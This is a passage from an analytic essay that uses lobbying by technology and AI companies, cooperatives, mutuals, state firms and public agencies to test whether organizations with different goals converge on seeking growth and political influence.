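These cooling-off rules have gaps. When Robert Khuzami, a former head of SEC enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC for its clients for a year, but the watchdog group POGO pointed out that he could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes. Congressional staff have to wait a year only if they earn at least 75 percent of a member's salary. After this rule took effect in 2007, some kept their pay just below the threshold. Others join lobbying firms without registering as lobbyists,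 and d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2020), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, found that such hires raised the firms' lobbying revenue by 10 to 20 percent.

There is some evidence that restrictions on taking industry jobs change how officials behave in office. Emery and Faccio cite Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva's research on state insurance commissioners in the US, 38 percent of whom went on to work in the industry. Those about to make this move supervised insurers' finances more leniently, and oversight was stricter where the law limited such moves.

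Emery and Faccio found that companies gained no extra contracts from people who had been out of government for more than two years. This is weak evidence that a two-year wait is long enough, because half of these people had been out for 14 years or more.

Waiting periods also have drawbacks. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that they could discourage talented people from becoming examiners and remove a reason for examiners to work hard. At the SEC, a ban could weaken enforcement if some lawyers are tough because they want to impress a future employer. Bank regulators already struggle to keep staff. About 88 percent of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later.

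### Companies' plans or individual careers

The evidence on access is more informative about Goal Pursuit than the evidence on leniency. When clients take their money elsewhere after a senator leaves, they are choosing what kind of influence to buy. According to Emery and Faccio, companies also hire more former officials from an agency after it tightens the rules on those companies. This suggests that the companies are responding deliberately to the agency's growing importance, although they may want help with compliance as much as influence.

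A patent examiner may be lenient toward a law firm without the firm having planned it. Firms advertise that they employ former examiners, and an examiner can infer that annoying them could hurt her chances of being hired. The firm gets more patents approved because the examiner is pursuing her own goal of a better job. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this would be capture only if the industry had intended it.

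Politicians respond to similar incentives. Egerod found in *The Lure of the Private Sector* that US senators were more likely to leave for private jobs when former senators with similar backgrounds were doing well as lobbyists. Companies and other clients together create the demand for these lobbyists by paying for access, even if none of them is trying to draw a particular senator out of office.

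Organizations with other goals can hire former officials too, but they may not gain as much. *Organized Interests & the Revolving Door*, a study of lobbying in the European Union, found that such hires benefited some types of organization but not others.

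## How technology companies came to lobby, 1998 to 2026

Large technology companies are now among the biggest lobbyists in Washington, but some of them once hardly lobbied at all. To find out why they started, we can look at what changed just before each company began spending on lobbying. If lawsuits usually came first, fear of legal action is a good candidate. If lobbying simply grew in step with revenue, there may have been no trigger.

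### Microsoft before and after the antitrust suit

Microsoft sent its first lobbyist to Washington in 1995, twenty years after the company was founded. He worked from a sales office in the Maryland suburbs. By then Microsoft's software ran most of the world's personal computers, and federal antitrust officials had been investigating the company for about five years. In May 1998, the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting the monopoly of its Windows operating system.

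Microsoft spent just under $4 million on federal lobbying that year and about $9 million a year by the mid-2000s. In 1999, its lobbyists urged Congress to cut the budget of the Justice Department's antitrust division, which was suing the company. This was almost certainly an attempt to weaken a regulator.

Microsoft was also growing. Its revenue rose from about $15 billion in 1998 to about $40 billion in 2005, and it spent between 0.02 and 0.03 percent of revenue on lobbying in both years. Growth therefore explains the later increase in lobbying about as well as the lawsuit does. It explains the late start less well, because Microsoft already had nearly $6 billion in revenue in 1995, when it had one in-house lobbyist.

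Microsoft agreed to settle the case in 2001, but its lobbying spending didn't fall back afterward. This fits Kerr and colleagues' finding that companies rarely stop lobbying once they start.

### Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple

The amounts below are for federal lobbying, rounded to the nearest million dollars. Searchable records begin in 1998, so Microsoft and Apple may have registered earlier.

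| Company | Founded | First registered lobbying | What came before the main increase | 2010 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1975 | By 1998 | Antitrust investigation and the 1998 suit | $7 million | $9 million | $9 million |
| Apple | 1976 | By 1998 | Senate tax hearing and e-book price-fixing ruling, 2013 | $2 million | $5 million | $7 million |
| Amazon | 1994 | About 2000 | Sales tax bills, government cloud contracts and drone rules, from 2013 | $2 million | $11 million | $19 million |
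| Google | 1998 | 2003 | Antitrust investigation, 2011 | $5 million | $15 million | $9 million |
| Facebook (now Meta) | 2004 | 2009 | Privacy complaints, then the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 | Under $1 million | $9 million | $20 million |

Google's early lobbying fits the legal explanation well. Its lobbying spending grew about seventyfold between 2005 and 2012, while its revenue grew about eightfold. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, opened an investigation of Google in 2011. Google's lobbying spending nearly doubled that year and again the next, although the company was also fighting an online piracy bill at the time.

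Fear of prosecutors explains Google's later lobbying much less well. Google dropped several of its outside lobbying firms in 2019, and in 2020 it spent less than half of what it had in 2018. The Justice Department sued it for monopolizing internet search in October 2020. If Google had lobbied mainly out of fear of prosecutors, it should have been spending more by then. It may have decided that lobbying couldn't stop a lawsuit, or it may have relied more on trade associations.

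Apple is the best evidence that size alone doesn't make a company lobby heavily. Steve Jobs, its cofounder, lobbied Congress in 1982 for a tax break on computers donated to schools, so the company knew early that laws could help it. But in 2012, when Apple was the most valuable company in the world, it spent only about $2 million on lobbying. Microsoft, with about half of Apple's revenue, spent four times as much. Apple's spending rose in 2013, when senators questioned its chief executive about untaxed foreign profits and a judge found that it had conspired to raise the price of e-books.

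Amazon's lobbying more than quadrupled between 2012 and 2016, well before the FTC sued it in 2023. Much of what it wanted was new business. It had won a contract to provide cloud computing to the CIA, and it needed permission to deliver packages by drone. It also supported a federal bill to make online sellers collect sales tax, although it had earlier resisted collecting the tax in the states. By then it had to collect the tax in more and more states anyway because it was building warehouses there, while many smaller sellers still didn't have to.

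Lobbying spending by Facebook, now Meta, rose from about $12 million in 2017 to about $20 million in 2020, after the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of users. The FTC sued to break the company up in December 2020 and lost in November 2025. Meta continued to lobby after the ruling, spending $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

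### The same companies in Brussels

European spending has grown as well. Two watchdog groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up the lobbying spending that the digital industry declares in the European Union's register. The total rose from €97 million a year in their 2021 count to €151 million in 2025. Meta's declared spending rose from about €5.5 million to €10 million, which made it the largest spender, ahead of Microsoft, Apple and Amazon at around €7 million each.

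In those years, the EU adopted laws on digital markets, online content and AI that apply directly to these companies. The companies' revenue was also rising, so the European evidence doesn't separate the explanations any better. But companies also lobby European Commission officials, who don't run for office. This makes it less likely that companies lobby because American campaigns are expensive and politicians there need donors.

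### AI developers with unusual missions

AI developers are a more interesting test because some began with goals other than profit. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. It added a business for investors in 2019, and in 2025 turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept control. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, also as a public benefit corporation, to make the arrival of powerful AI go safely. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of the company's board.

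Both companies also have investors who expect a return, and Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. They are therefore somewhere between a charity and an ordinary investor-owned firm.

OpenAI and Anthropic both first reported lobbying in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and each spent less than $300,000 that year. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly twice as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much, according to تافي (2026), in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تنفق ملايين الدولارات على «جماعات الضغط»*. Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

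POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives amounts for the same three companies that add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported, so its figures show the trend but can't be combined with the half-year totals.

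Meta still spends far more than either developer, but its third-quarter total rose only from $5.8 million in 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) to $5.9 million a year later (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). The rapid growth is among the newcomers. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* notes that the chipmakers Intel and Qualcomm cut their lobbying budgets substantially in 2025.

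These sums are tiny compared with the companies' other spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, about 5,000 times what the company had spent on lobbying in the previous quarter. An organization that wanted political influence as much as computing power would spend a larger share of its budget on lobbying, unless it thought that more lobbyists wouldn't help.

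### Two networks of super PACs

Lobbying reports leave out the larger sums that AI companies and their leaders have put into elections and political advocacy. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations to AI-linked super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The donors include OpenAI, Anthropic and a few wealthy individuals, and the total combines donations made in support of opposing policies. The center wants strict limits on such money.

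The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors.

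The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group in the network, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). That is more than eleven times what the company spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because one donor's money for policy work lets a network spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

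The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped write the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

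Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI staff objected, and that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have funded groups that oppose it. It makes little sense to infer a company's goals from its president's or its employees' donations when the two fund opposing campaigns.

### The November 2026 elections

The industry did badly on election night. By Stan's count, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

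*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combines spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries. In the first twelve competitive races to be decided, their super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the money spent on the losing side came from cryptocurrency groups trying to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio, so most of the total was not AI industry spending.

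The results are poor evidence of whether the spending influenced votes. Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Republicans backed by Public First lost in the same national swing as those backed by Leading the Future. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a pre-election poll in which fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centers as their most important issue.

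Both networks also put money into races that weren't close. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Backing a sure winner can't change who sits in Congress, but the donor may hope the winner will be more receptive to them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

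The elections are more informative about Goal Pursuit. Two groups of donors with opposing aims built networks of the same design, each with one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. Instrumental convergence predicts this similarity in means. But Leading the Future copied its model from a cryptocurrency super PAC, and Public First was responding to Leading the Future, so imitation and rivalry could also explain it.

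### What the companies asked for

AI companies agree on some requests. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and military purchasing. Developers also want a say in how the government screens new models, how quickly data centers get built and powered, and whether they must release their models' underlying code. These issues directly affect the companies' revenue, whatever their founders intended.

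They disagree mostly about how strictly the government should regulate AI. The backers of Leading the Future argue that fifty sets of state rules would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Anthropic has asked for safety standards and for export controls, which limit what American companies may sell to China. Google's stated goals are ones almost nobody would oppose. It says it wants federal laws that strengthen American leadership and ensure that companies develop AI responsibly.

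A company's specific proposals can also differ from its general position. In October 2026, OpenAI, whose president had helped pay for the campaign against state laws, suggested amendments to strengthen California's AI safety law. The same week, AI safety advocates were attacking a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic. One of them, Nathan Calvin, said the draft would probably make it harder for a court to block the development of a dangerous model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of*). A member of Anthropic's federal affairs team replied that the company was still working to strengthen its proposal.

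The industry hasn't gotten everything it lobbied for. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that companies failed to persuade Congress to stop states from regulating AI. She considers the federal government's otherwise light approach a direct result of lobbying. But Donald Trump's administration had said it wanted flexible rules, so it might have chosen much the same approach without lobbying.

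### Binding rules or regulatory capture

Amodei's November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed binding federal rules for the most advanced AI developers. These developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture."

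Sacks's charge has some support in economic theory. Stigler thought established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors, and a rule that costs every developer $50 million a year would barely affect Anthropic but could ruin a startup. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat Earle interviewed, makes this point about the company: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." A compulsory wait would also make it harder for a rival to overtake the leaders with one sudden advance. Anthropic made the proposal while preparing to sell shares, when investors would value protection from competition.

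One argument that Anthropic is sincere is that the rules would apply to it too. The government could block its training runs, and a waiting period would most hurt the company with the strongest model. Anthropic's founders were also worried about dangerous AI before they had any market to protect. Exempting small developers would largely solve the problem for startups. California's law, for example, reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

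Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, the plan isn't capture yet, because no policy has changed. Sacks is in effect predicting that the rules would serve Anthropic at the public's expense and accusing the company of intending this. Anthropic's future lobbying should provide better evidence. If the company supports exemptions for small rivals and keeps supporting the provisions that burden it most, it is more likely to be sincere. If it quietly tries to weaken those provisions while supporting the ones that burden others, Sacks will have a much stronger case.

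Anthropic's lobbying would be more significant evidence of instrumental convergence if the company sought influence mainly to make AI safer than if it did so to protect its profits. Many investor-owned firms already seek influence to protect profits, whereas a safety motive would show that an organization with a different final goal uses the same means. Even then, influence may be almost part of Anthropic's mission, as it is for an advocacy group, because it would be hard to make AI safe worldwide without changing any laws.

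### Which explanation fits the timing

The legal explanation fits Microsoft in the 1990s and Google in 2011 and 2012, but it fits more recent events less well. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) links $20 million of lobbying by eleven companies and their trade associations in the first quarter of 2026 to court defeats over harm to children. But the verdicts came in late March, near the end of the quarter. The trials may have worried companies before then, but Meta, which lost in court, spent 15 percent less on lobbying in the next quarter.

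AI developers also started lobbying before their most serious legal trouble. The FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), after both companies had been increasing their lobbying spending for years. When the government used export restrictions to halt the release of Anthropic's Fable model that June, the company had already set its own lobbying record in the first quarter.

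A company's size seems to affect how much it spends on lobbying more than it affects when it starts. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than fourteen times its revenue a year earlier, while its lobbying spending nearly tripled. Lobbying came to about 0.02 percent of revenue, close to Microsoft's share in 1998. But Anthropic registered to lobby when it was a small startup, and Apple was enormous before it spent much on lobbying.

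Government contracts help explain Amazon's increase in lobbying. They are less likely to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic began lobbying in 2023, because the Pentagon didn't announce its first large contracts with them until 2025. Sincere policy aims could explain why Anthropic lobbied while it was still small. But OpenAI started in the same year and has often wanted different rules, so the two companies' missions probably don't explain the timing. Both started when Congress had suddenly become interested in AI.

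The timing therefore fits best with a broader trigger than lawsuits. Companies began to spend heavily when the government took an interest in their business, whether it was prosecuting them, buying from them or writing new rules. This is consistent with influence being useful under certain conditions. It doesn't show that influence is useful for almost any goal, because the five older companies all wanted profit. They are also a biased sample, since people study them because they became so large.

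A large company that stayed out of lobbying would be especially informative. Suppose an AI developer with $10 billion in revenue faced the same bills as OpenAI and Anthropic but had no lobbyists and joined no trade association, and neither it nor its executives gave money to candidates. If its directors had considered lobbying and decided it wasn't worth the trouble, that would count against the idea that any capable organization in that position seeks influence. If Congress then passed rules that hurt the company and spared its rivals, that would still support Goal Realization. If the company did as well as its rivals, influence might be worth less than they think, or the company might have benefited from lobbying they paid for.

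## Cooperatives, mutuals and state-owned enterprises

The older technology companies all wanted profit for their investors, which could explain why they came to lobby. Cooperatives belong to their workers, customers or suppliers, mutual insurers to their policyholders, and state-owned enterprises to governments. All three sell goods or services, often in competition with investor-owned firms. If they seek growth and influence as eagerly as those firms do, profit for investors can't be the whole explanation.

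### Why some firms belong to farmers or customers

The law professor Henry Hansmann explains ownership by weighing two kinds of cost. *Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) defines owners as the people who control a firm and receive its net earnings. Owners nearly always deal with the firm in another way too, by supplying capital, labor or crops, or by buying its products. An investor-owned firm is therefore a kind of cooperative whose members supply capital.

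Dealing with a firm you don't own can be costly. Sugar beets are heavy and spoil, so a farmer may have only one factory within reach, and its owners can offer a low price. But owning a firm has drawbacks too, because the owners have to supervise managers, bear risks and agree with one another.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that investors own the factory and spend $1 million a year supervising its managers. Farmers who fear low prices plant too few beets and spend too much time haggling, which costs another $4 million. If the farmers owned the factory, supervision and meetings might cost $2 million, and nervous lenders might charge an extra $1 million in interest. Farmer ownership would then cost $3 million a year and investor ownership $5 million, so Hansmann would expect the farmers to buy the factory unless the law or taxes got in the way.

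Farm cooperatives also tend to handle a single crop, although selling several would spread their risks. Hansmann thinks they do this so that their members want the same things from the firm. If so, they give up a chance to expand in order to keep their members in agreement.

His account makes it harder to compare types of owner. Cooperatives arise where markets work badly for some group, so they may lobby differently because of their industry rather than their ownership. In his account, all owners also want the firm to leave them better off, so their goals vary less than the firms' legal forms suggest.

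### Ward's workshop

In 1958 the economist Benjamin Ward, who had Yugoslavia's worker-managed firms in mind, modeled a firm that maximizes income per worker instead of profit. Suppose a workshop makes tables and pays $125,000 a year for rent and machines, however many people work there. Investors would pay each worker $40,000 and keep what is left. The members of a cooperative would divide everything that remains after the fixed cost equally. (These figures are also made up.)

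| Workers | Tables a year | Income per member at $1,000 a table | Investors' profit at $1,000 a table | Income per member at $1,500 a table | Investors' profit at $1,500 a table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 320 | $48,750 | $35,000 | $88,750 | $195,000 |
| 5 | 375 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $87,500 | $237,500 |
| 6 | 420 | $49,167 | $55,000 | $84,167 | $265,000 |
| 7 | 455 | $47,143 | $50,000 | $79,643 | $277,500 |

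At $1,000 a table, a sixth worker adds $45,000 in sales. Investors gain $5,000 by hiring her, after paying her wage. But the members of a five-person cooperative already receive $50,000 each, so adding her would lower their income. If the price rises to $1,500, investors expand to seven workers, while the cooperative's members would each earn the most with four.

The cooperative shrinks because of the fixed cost. A fifth member reduces each member's share of that cost by $6,250, regardless of the price of tables. But she also reduces output per member from 80 tables to 75, which costs each member $5,000 at the lower price and $7,500 at the higher one.

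The members of Ward's cooperative want money as much as the investors do, but they have less to gain from a larger firm. If real cooperatives behaved this way, growth would depend heavily on a firm's final goal, but there are reasons to doubt that they do. One member would have to leave for the other four to gain $1,250 each, and any member who might be the one to leave has reason to vote against the cut. Alves, Burdin and Dean (2016), in *Workplace democracy and job flows*, add that Ward's result may not hold for firms that make several products or can vary inputs other than labor.

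### How worker cooperatives respond to good times

The plywood mills of the Pacific Northwest allow an unusually fair comparison between cooperatives and investor-owned firms, because both kinds operated side by side and none could influence the price of plywood. Craig and Pencavel (1992), in *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives*, studied 41 mills in Washington state between 1968 and 1986. When the price of plywood rose by 10 percent, employment rose by about 7 percent at unionized investor-owned mills and hardly at all at cooperatives. Hourly earnings rose by about 9 percent at cooperatives and 2 percent at the unionized mills.

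Output at the cooperatives also rose by about 9 percent, half the increase at the unionized mills, so Craig and Pencavel did not find the shrinkage Ward predicted. Pencavel's teaching notes, *Worker Cooperatives* (2018), give a different estimate of only 2 percent, which could be due to chance but is still not a fall.

Pencavel estimates that the cooperative mills produced about 13.5 percent more than unionized mills from the same logs, machines and hours of work, so inefficiency did not hold them back. Investors with such an advantage would probably have tried to expand faster.

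Italian cooperatives behave more like other firms. *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi, 2006) found that a temporary 10 percent rise in sales increased employment by almost 4 percent at investor-owned firms and by about 2.5 percent at cooperatives. Both kinds of firm increased their capital by about 2 percent.

Since founders choose a firm's legal form, some of these differences may have existed from the start. *Buying Out the Means of Production* (Benveniste 2025) therefore compares Italian firms bought by their workers, usually when the firms were in financial trouble, with similar firms that restructured under conventional ownership. The buyouts reduced employment by about 35 percent at first, mainly because people quit. The gap closed within three years, so worker ownership evidently doesn't keep a firm small permanently.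 The study found no significant effect on investment.

Alves and colleagues found that employment in Uruguay grew by an average of 0.17 percent a month at worker cooperatives and 0.30 percent at conventional firms between 1996 and 2009. Cooperative members had very stable jobs, but the employees whom cooperatives hired without making them members had even higher turnover than employees of conventional firms. Members thus protected their own positions and let non-members bear the changes in employment. The law required cooperatives to have at least six members, so the rarity of very small ones isn't good evidence that cooperatives want to be large.

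The best-known group of worker cooperatives, Mondragon in Spain's Basque Country, does try to grow. Tulankide's *MONDRAGON achieved a turnover of €11,322 million and created 1,346 new jobs* reports a workforce of 71,415 in 2025, and Hadfield's (2026) *Mondragon sets out growth plans at its annual congress* describes plans for three new businesses by the end of 2026. Creating jobs is one of Mondragon's stated purposes, so growth is part of its mission as well as a means to it.

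*Worker Cooperatives and the Financial Crisis* describes how Mondragon cut pay by 8 percent in 2009 to avoid large job losses, although it did lay off some hired workers. Its member cooperatives also help to cover one another's losses, which should make membership valuable to any of them that wants to survive. Yet two of the largest, Ulma and Orona, voted to leave Mondragon in 2022. Enpresa Bidea's *Onnera Groupek Fagor Taldea utziko du* (2026) reports that 70 percent of Onnera's members voted in November 2026 to leave Fagor, a smaller group within Mondragon. Cooperatives that belong to a larger group have to contribute money and give up some independence, and these members apparently decided that membership was not worth it.

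### Farmers who lobby like a corporation

It is much clearer that cooperatives seek political influence than that they seek growth. Italian cooperatives formed a confederation in 1886 mainly to pressure the government, and Pencavel and colleagues report that it won them tax exemptions and preferential access to public works.

American Crystal Sugar belongs to some 2,500 beet growers in Minnesota and North Dakota. It reported $3.5 million of lobbying in four filings through January 2026, according to congress.wiki's *American Crystal Sugar Company*. It lobbies mainly on the federal sugar program. The government lends money to sugar processors, who can hand over their sugar instead of repaying, so the loan rate works as a minimum price. The government also limits imports. In July 2025, Congress raised the loan rate for refined beet sugar from 25.38 to 32.77 cents a pound. American Crystal makes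 roughly 3 billion pounds of sugar a year, so each one-cent difference in the price per pound is worth about $30 million to its members.

The cooperative also has a political action committee (PAC), which gave $2.3 million in the 2011–12 election cycle. Roll Call's *Legislators Get Extra Sugar* (2013) reports that the PAC gave $177,500 in one month, mostly to members of congressional committees that handled issues such as farming, energy and taxes. By the end of February 2025, it had spent only about $91,000 in the new cycle but had $1.75 million in hand, according to ProPublica's *American Crystal Sugar Company Political Action Committee*. Smaller sugar cooperatives also have PACs, which operate on a smaller scale. ProPublica's *Minn Dak Farmers Cooperative Sugar Pac (Mdspac)* shows that Minn-Dak's PAC spent about $183,000 in the first half of 2025.

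Few investor-owned firms the size of American Crystal Sugar spend nearly as much on politics. In 2011–12, the cooperative's political action committee gave about 600 times as much as the median company in Fowler and colleagues' study of campaign donations gave per cycle. MPR News' *American Crystal Sugar has outsized influence in DC* (2011) found that the cooperative spent about as much on lobbying as Cargill, an investor-owned food company almost 100 times its size.

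American Crystal's political donations probably have more to do with sugar than with cooperative ownership. Unlike the median company, it sells a product whose price is largely determined by a government program. So do two investor-owned competitors, the Florida cane companies Florida Crystals and U.S. Sugar, which are also well known for their political donations. The growers who own American Crystal want a high price for sugar, just as shareholders would. They were also tough employers, locking out about 1,300 union workers for nearly two years from 2011 in a contract dispute.

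Credit unions, which are banks owned by their depositors, have used lobbying to grow. In February 1998, commercial banks won a Supreme Court ruling that federal credit unions could not combine employees of unrelated companies in one membership. Credit unions and their members lobbied Congress, which legalized the practice less than six months later. The same law also gave the banks a limit on how much credit unions could lend to businesses. In 2025, credit unions campaigned to keep their exemption from federal income tax, and Congress did not change it.

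Rural electric cooperatives also defend a tax exemption. To keep it, they must get at least 85 percent of their income from members. A 2017 tax law made government grants count as outside income, so a cooperative could have lost its exemption by accepting money to repair storm damage. The cooperatives lobbied for a correction, and Congress passed one in 2019. In 2022, Congress set aside $9.7 billion to help the cooperatives pay for cleaner power.

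Repairing power lines directly serves an electric cooperative's mission, so the storm grants are some of the better evidence here that influence is useful for goals other than profit. The evidence on why cooperatives seek influence is weaker. Turnout in their board elections is often very low, which leaves managers a lot of freedom, and managers welcome a larger budget whether or not the members benefit.

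### Members who vote to end the mutual

Mutuals include insurers and British building societies, which take savings and lend money for houses. Hansmann explains that American customers once bought whole-life insurance only from mutuals, because the investors who owned other insurers could have gambled with the premiums or paid them out to themselves. After states began to regulate insurers' reserves in the nineteenth century, customers had less need for the protection of mutual ownership.

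Members can usually vote to turn a mutual into an investor-owned company, a step called demutualization. In 1989 Abbey National became the first building society to demutualize, and Halifax and several others followed in 1997. Managers said they needed investors' capital to expand, but they could also expect higher pay at a listed company. Members received shares they could sell at once, often for more than £1,000.

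Some members were keener on conversion than their boards, so managers' desire to run something bigger does not fully explain it. In 1999, a majority of voting members at Bradford & Bingley supported conversion, which a plumber named Stephen Major had proposed against the board's advice. Someone with £200 in an account would gain far more from a £1,000 payment than from years of a slightly better interest rate. The payments came largely from reserves that earlier members had built up.

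Nationwide's members narrowly rejected a similar proposal in 1998. The society had already begun requiring new members to give any windfall from a conversion to charity, so that nobody would open an account just to vote for a payout. This is one of the clearest organizational examples of Bostrom's goal-content integrity, although the rule also protected the directors' jobs.

The conversions count against the idea that organizations generally guard their goals, since thousands of savers gave up their society's purpose for cash. They don't show that members were indifferent to survival, because the business carried on and the branches stayed open. The converted societies proved less durable than members had reason to expect, and within twenty years of Abbey National's conversion, none was still an independent bank.

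Other owners have given up control when they no longer needed it. Hansmann thinks brokers sold their stock exchanges to investors because new ways of trading had made it harder for an exchange to exploit its customers. The workers at Olympia Veneer, the first plywood cooperative, sold the business to a large plywood company in 1954 after about thirty successful years.

### State firms and the ministries above them

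The Hungarian economist János Kornai gave the standard explanation of why state-owned firms grow too much. In socialist Hungary, a firm that lost money could usually count on a subsidy, a tax break or a new loan. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. He and Ágnes Matits found that the state took so much from profitable firms and gave so much to unprofitable ones that a firm's profit before these transfers was a poor guide to its profit afterwards. Managers had little reason to refuse a new factory if somebody else would cover the losses, and they stood to gain from spending their time bargaining with the ministry.

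A soft budget constraint makes survival less urgent as a subgoal, at least for a firm with reliable allies in government. It also makes influence more valuable, because officials rather than customers decide whether the firm gets money.

Norway's Statoil, by contrast, became rich without a rescue. The state founded it in 1972 and gave it a large share of new oil fields. Its first chief executive, Arve Johnsen, had been a junior minister for the Labour Party. By the early 1980s, politicians worried that Statoil's income would make it too powerful for the government to control, and in 1984 parliament agreed to transfer much of the company's cash flow directly to the state. In 1987, Johnsen and the board resigned after a refinery project at Mongstad went billions of kroner over budget. Statoil grew much as Jensen's oil companies did when they had cash to spend, but the state, as its owner, stopped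 it.

In China, the heads of the largest state companies have the rank of vice minister, so a company's head may outrank its regulator. Employees of state oil companies long dominated the committee that drafted fuel standards, and cleaner fuel arrived later than environmental officials wanted. A private refiner would have had the same reason to delay, because the upgrades were expensive. But influence didn't protect every state firm. From the late 1990s, China closed or sold tens of thousands of smaller ones, and more than 20 million people lost their jobs.

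### What the owners change

Ownership seems to affect how much an organization grows more than whether it seeks political influence. Worker cooperatives protect their members' jobs and raise pay when business is good, while investor-owned firms hire more people. State firms can keep growing on borrowed or public money after an investor would have stopped investing. But beet growers, depositors and oil executives, in three kinds of organization, all lobbied the government when it controlled their prices, markets or taxes.

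This is some evidence for Goal Pursuit, but these organizations' goals do not differ much. Most members want money from their cooperative, whether as wages, crop payments or cheaper loans. Competition also makes the organizations' goals more similar. A cooperative that pays its growers much less than a rival factory will lose them, and a credit union that charges more than a nearby bank will lose borrowers, whatever their charters say.

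Suppose, then, that the rival to the usefulness hypothesis is that organizations seek influence to raise their owners' incomes, whoever the owners are, rather than the profit hypothesis. If the chance that cooperatives lobby were 80 percent under the usefulness hypothesis and 75 percent under this rival, observing them lobby would raise confidence in the usefulness hypothesis from 50 percent to only about 52 percent.

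## Public agencies and nonprofits: budgets, growth and influence

Unlike a cooperative, a county health department or charity hospital has no members or owners who can take its surplus. If such organizations grow and lobby, owners' profit can't be the reason. But a bigger health department may vaccinate more children, advance its director's career, or please the legislators who voted for the money, and you can't tell from its budget alone which of these mattered.

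### Niskanen's bureau

The standard theory of why agencies grow comes from the economist William Niskanen's 1971 book on bureaucracy, though he had already set out its core in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968). Officials may want a high salary, power, a good reputation, jobs to hand out, or an agency that is easy to run. Niskanen argued that a larger budget helps with all of these, so officials will seek the largest budget they can get. He thought this would hold even for officials who care little about money and mainly want to make changes in the public interest. In effect, he regarded a larger budget as a convergent subgoal for officials.

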